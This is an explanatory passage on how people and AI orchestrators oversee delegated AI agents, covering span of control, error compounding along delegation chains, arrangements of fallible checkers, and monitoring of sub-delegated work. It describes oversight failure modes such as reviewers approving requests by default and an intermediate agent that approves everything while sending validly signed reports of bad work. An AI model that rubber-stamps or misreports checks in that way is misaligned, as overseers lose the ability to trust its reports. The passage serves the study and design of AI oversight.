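The commander mostly ordered groups of robots to do tasks such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots, planned their routes and replaced those with low batteries. One picture of the display shows the swarm starting a mission in six groups, so the commander was making far fewer than 100 separate decisions. The study is also better evidence about workload than about missed errors, and both commanders belonged to the team that developed the system.

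The numbers are much smaller for people who supervise coding agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The most each participant had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who described sending small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

Sixteen people then did two sets of six programming tasks. They used only the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for one set, and for the other they also had a dashboard that helped plan the work and flagged agents waiting for input. With the dashboard, the average peak rose from 2.31 to 3.25 agents, and participants completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

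This experiment can't establish how many agents one person can safely oversee, because participants did not have to review the code and each session lasted only 20 minutes. With six tasks, some of which depended on each other, participants also had little use for more than a few agents. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5. Nobody could read everything that even one agent writes at that speed, so the number of agents a person can oversee depends on how much of their output can safely go unread.

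A delegator can measure how many agents its overseer can handle by planting errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the shop's reviewer catches 16 of 20 with three agents but only 7 of 20 (35%) with eight, eight is probably too many, because checked delegation broke even at a 40% catch rate. The shop can then slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add a reviewer.

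Sending people fewer approval requests also helps. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive too many may start approving them by default. They suggest letting routine steps through and requiring a justification when the task is important or uncertain.

### Which limits apply to AI overseers

An AI overseer doesn't get tired, and its operator can run multiple copies of it. When each result can be judged separately, the number of agents that can be overseen therefore depends mainly on cost. Extra copies can check more work, but they will tend to miss the same errors.

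Combining results is harder to divide. Five subagents produce 10 pairs of results that might conflict, and twenty produce 190. If one orchestrator has to read all the reports, its context window limits how many it can handle. Fifty reports of 4,000 tokens each would fill a 200,000-token window, leaving no room to work on the answer. Shorter reports help only if they keep the details that matter. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck because of latency and limited computation, much as a human manager can because of limited attention.

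In team-size experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, gains stopped at about five to seven agents, which gives a rough idea of where such limits might lie. But the researchers scored whole teams, so something other than the orchestrator may have limited the gains. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison for coding agents. It runs Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without subagents, keeping the model, prompt, environment and time budget the same. This design can isolate the effect of having subagents, but finding the best number of subagents would require testing different numbers.

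*OrchVis* (2025) proposes putting an orchestrator between a person and the agents, because the effort of directly coordinating agents grows at least in proportion to their number. The person then reads summaries instead of every agent's output. However, the orchestrator adds a link to the chain of delegation.

### How errors compound in a chain

Assigning fewer agents to each overseer gives the overseer more time per agent but makes the chain of delegation longer. To reach 64 executing agents, an instruction passes through two handovers if each overseer handles 8 agents, and six if each handles 2. If each handover preserves the instruction 95% of the time, it arrives intact 90% of the time after two handovers and 74% of the time after six.

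If a chain has *n* links and each succeeds with probability *q*, the whole chain succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 95% per link, ten links succeed 60% of the time. If overseers catch and correct 80% of the errors at each link, only 1% of links end in an error, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The longest chain that meets a target depends heavily on *q*:

| Success per link | Longest chain with at least 90% success | Longest chain with at least 50% success |
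| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2 links | 13 links |
| 99% | 10 links | 68 links |
| 99.9% | 105 links | 692 links |

This calculation assumes that every link must succeed, that all links are equally reliable, and that they fail independently. If one misunderstanding tends to make several links fail together, the chain will succeed more often than the formula predicts. A later agent may also repair an earlier mistake.

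The 90% figure also assumes that someone corrects every error an overseer catches. If a rejection ends the job instead, the chain still succeeds only 60% of the time. It stops in about 33% of cases and delivers a wrong result in about 7%. If the overseers also reject 5% of correct work, and those rejections end the job too, success falls to 36%.

Checking only the final result of a chain may take less total work than checking every link. Suppose a chain has ten links, each done correctly 95% of the time, and an overseer catches 80% of errors and accepts all correct work. If the overseer checks only the final result and the whole chain restarts after a rejection, about 88% of accepted results are right, compared with 90% if it checks every link and only rejected links are redone. Checking only at the end requires an average of about 14.7 links of work and 1.5 checks, while checking every link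 requires 10.4 of each. If a final check takes as much work as a check of one link, checking only at the end takes less total work when a check takes more than about half as much work as a link. It is a poor choice if a link does something irreversible.

Checks at each link can also miss errors in the instructions. For example, the owner asks for discount codes that expire at midnight where the customer lives. The first agent tells the second to use "the customer's time zone", and the second tells a third to use the time zone of the billing address. The third agent's code passes a check against its brief, but a customer who has moved abroad gets the wrong expiry time. An overseer would need the owner's original request to notice the error.

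Tomašev and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of the *zone of indifference*, management theory's name for the instructions a subordinate will carry out without question. If the zone is wide, a small misunderstanding passes down the chain unchallenged. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context. In the example, the owner could have answered a question from the second agent in a minute, but an agent that asks about everything reduces the owner's span of control.

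### Arranging fallible checkers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of combining people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project has to pass every checker. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. Suppose each checker accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and they make mistakes independently. With the shop's delegatee, which is right 80% of the time, the value per change before any costs is:

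| Rule | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Value if an error costs $100 | Value if an error costs $300 | Value if an error costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 90% | 20% | $68.00 | $60.00 | $32.00 |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | $64.00 | $62.40 | $56.80 |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | $72.00 | $57.60 | $7.20 |

Accepting work with either approval is best when an error costs less than 225 dollars, and requiring both approvals is best when it costs more. This threshold would be lower if the delegatee were wrong more often.

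A second checker is also worth adding only if it saves more than it costs. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost. In a hierarchy, the second checker sees only what the first accepts, and in a polyarchy only what the first rejects. If each check costs 5 dollars, a single checker is best when an error costs between about 188 and 344 dollars. The shop's usual error cost of 300 dollars falls within that range, so a second checker isn't worth adding there.

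Adding levels of approval soon blocks good work. When five checkers must all approve, almost no bad work gets through, but only 59% of good work does. This is a reason to keep chains of approval short even when every approver is fairly good.

Correlated mistakes reduce the benefit of a second checker, and perfect correlation removes it, whether work needs both approvals or only one. If the two checkers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among good work and among bad work, requiring both approvals lets through 12% of bad work, compared with 4% if the verdicts were independent. Accepting work on either approval lets through 94.5% of good work, compared with 99% for independent verdicts.

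Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of model on 174,384 votes in which 28 language models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, used these estimates to choose how many approvals a committee should require, and measured the losses on the other half.

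A simple majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of error is, while assuming that the models made mistakes independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations between their mistakes reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77. A delegator without data on correlations can therefore still gain a lot by considering which kind of error is worse. Sampling the same model three times was hardly better than taking one vote. Many of the errors in the programs and mathematical solutions were planted, so the best rule for real delegated work may differ.

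### When the delegatee delegates

Suppose agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. The quality of that part now depends on how well C does it and how well B checks it, not on how well B would have done it. Suppose C is right 80% of the time and B accepts 95% of C's correct work. If B catches 80% of C's errors, 95% of what B passes on is right. If B catches only 40%, that falls to 86%. For a programming task, a mediocre programmer that checks carefully could therefore be a better choice for B than an excellent one that approves nearly everything.

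A therefore needs evidence that B can choose and check other agents. It could ask B to pick from several candidates whose records A already has, then give B a batch of their work to check, with known errors in it. Simulations by Oren and by Afanador and colleagues tested ways of learning which agents delegate well, but they used simple artificial agents and did not test how well anyone checked the work.

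When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't monitor C directly, because it has no agreement with C and B may not want to reveal who its supplier is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, write a report on C's performance and sign it cryptographically before sending it to A. When the work is finished, B also hands over the signed statements from further down the chain. A checks B's work, and then checks that B properly verified C's.

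The signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong. If B approves everything, A will receive validly signed approvals of bad work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process. To be useful, the certificate should be based on measurements of how often B catches bad work and how often it rejects good work, for the kind of work C is doing. A should also redo a few of B's checks itself. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal, so its effect on error rates is unknown.

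Permissions should get narrower at each step. An agent that delegates part of a task passes on only the access that part needs, which Tomašev and colleagues call *privilege attenuation*. In the shop, A might be able to edit the whole website, B only the checkout code, and C only the file with the expiry rule. The owner can also limit which permissions B may grant and cancel access along the whole chain if something looks wrong.

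These limits reduce the damage from an error more than the chance of one. They may make errors more likely if C can't read a file it needs, so it often makes sense to let C read more than it can edit. *TeamBench* enforced permissions, but it fixed them in advance for three agents and did not test narrowing them along a chain.

B may be good at its own work without being able to judge whether C is trustworthy. In that case, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B ask an outside verifier to review the plan and approve the transfer of permissions. This is a small hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, since both B and the verifier have to accept C. The second check will keep out many more unsuitable agents if the verifier has its own test results for C, but few more if the verifier reads the same self-description that convinced B.

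For long chains, they also propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Compensation can cover the shop's loss but can't undo an irreversible step, so an agent should always stop and ask before taking one. For other steps, the shop could use the success rate per link to decide how often to stop. If it wants 90% of jobs to be right at each stop, it could stop after two links when each link is 95% reliable, or after ten when each is 99% reliable.
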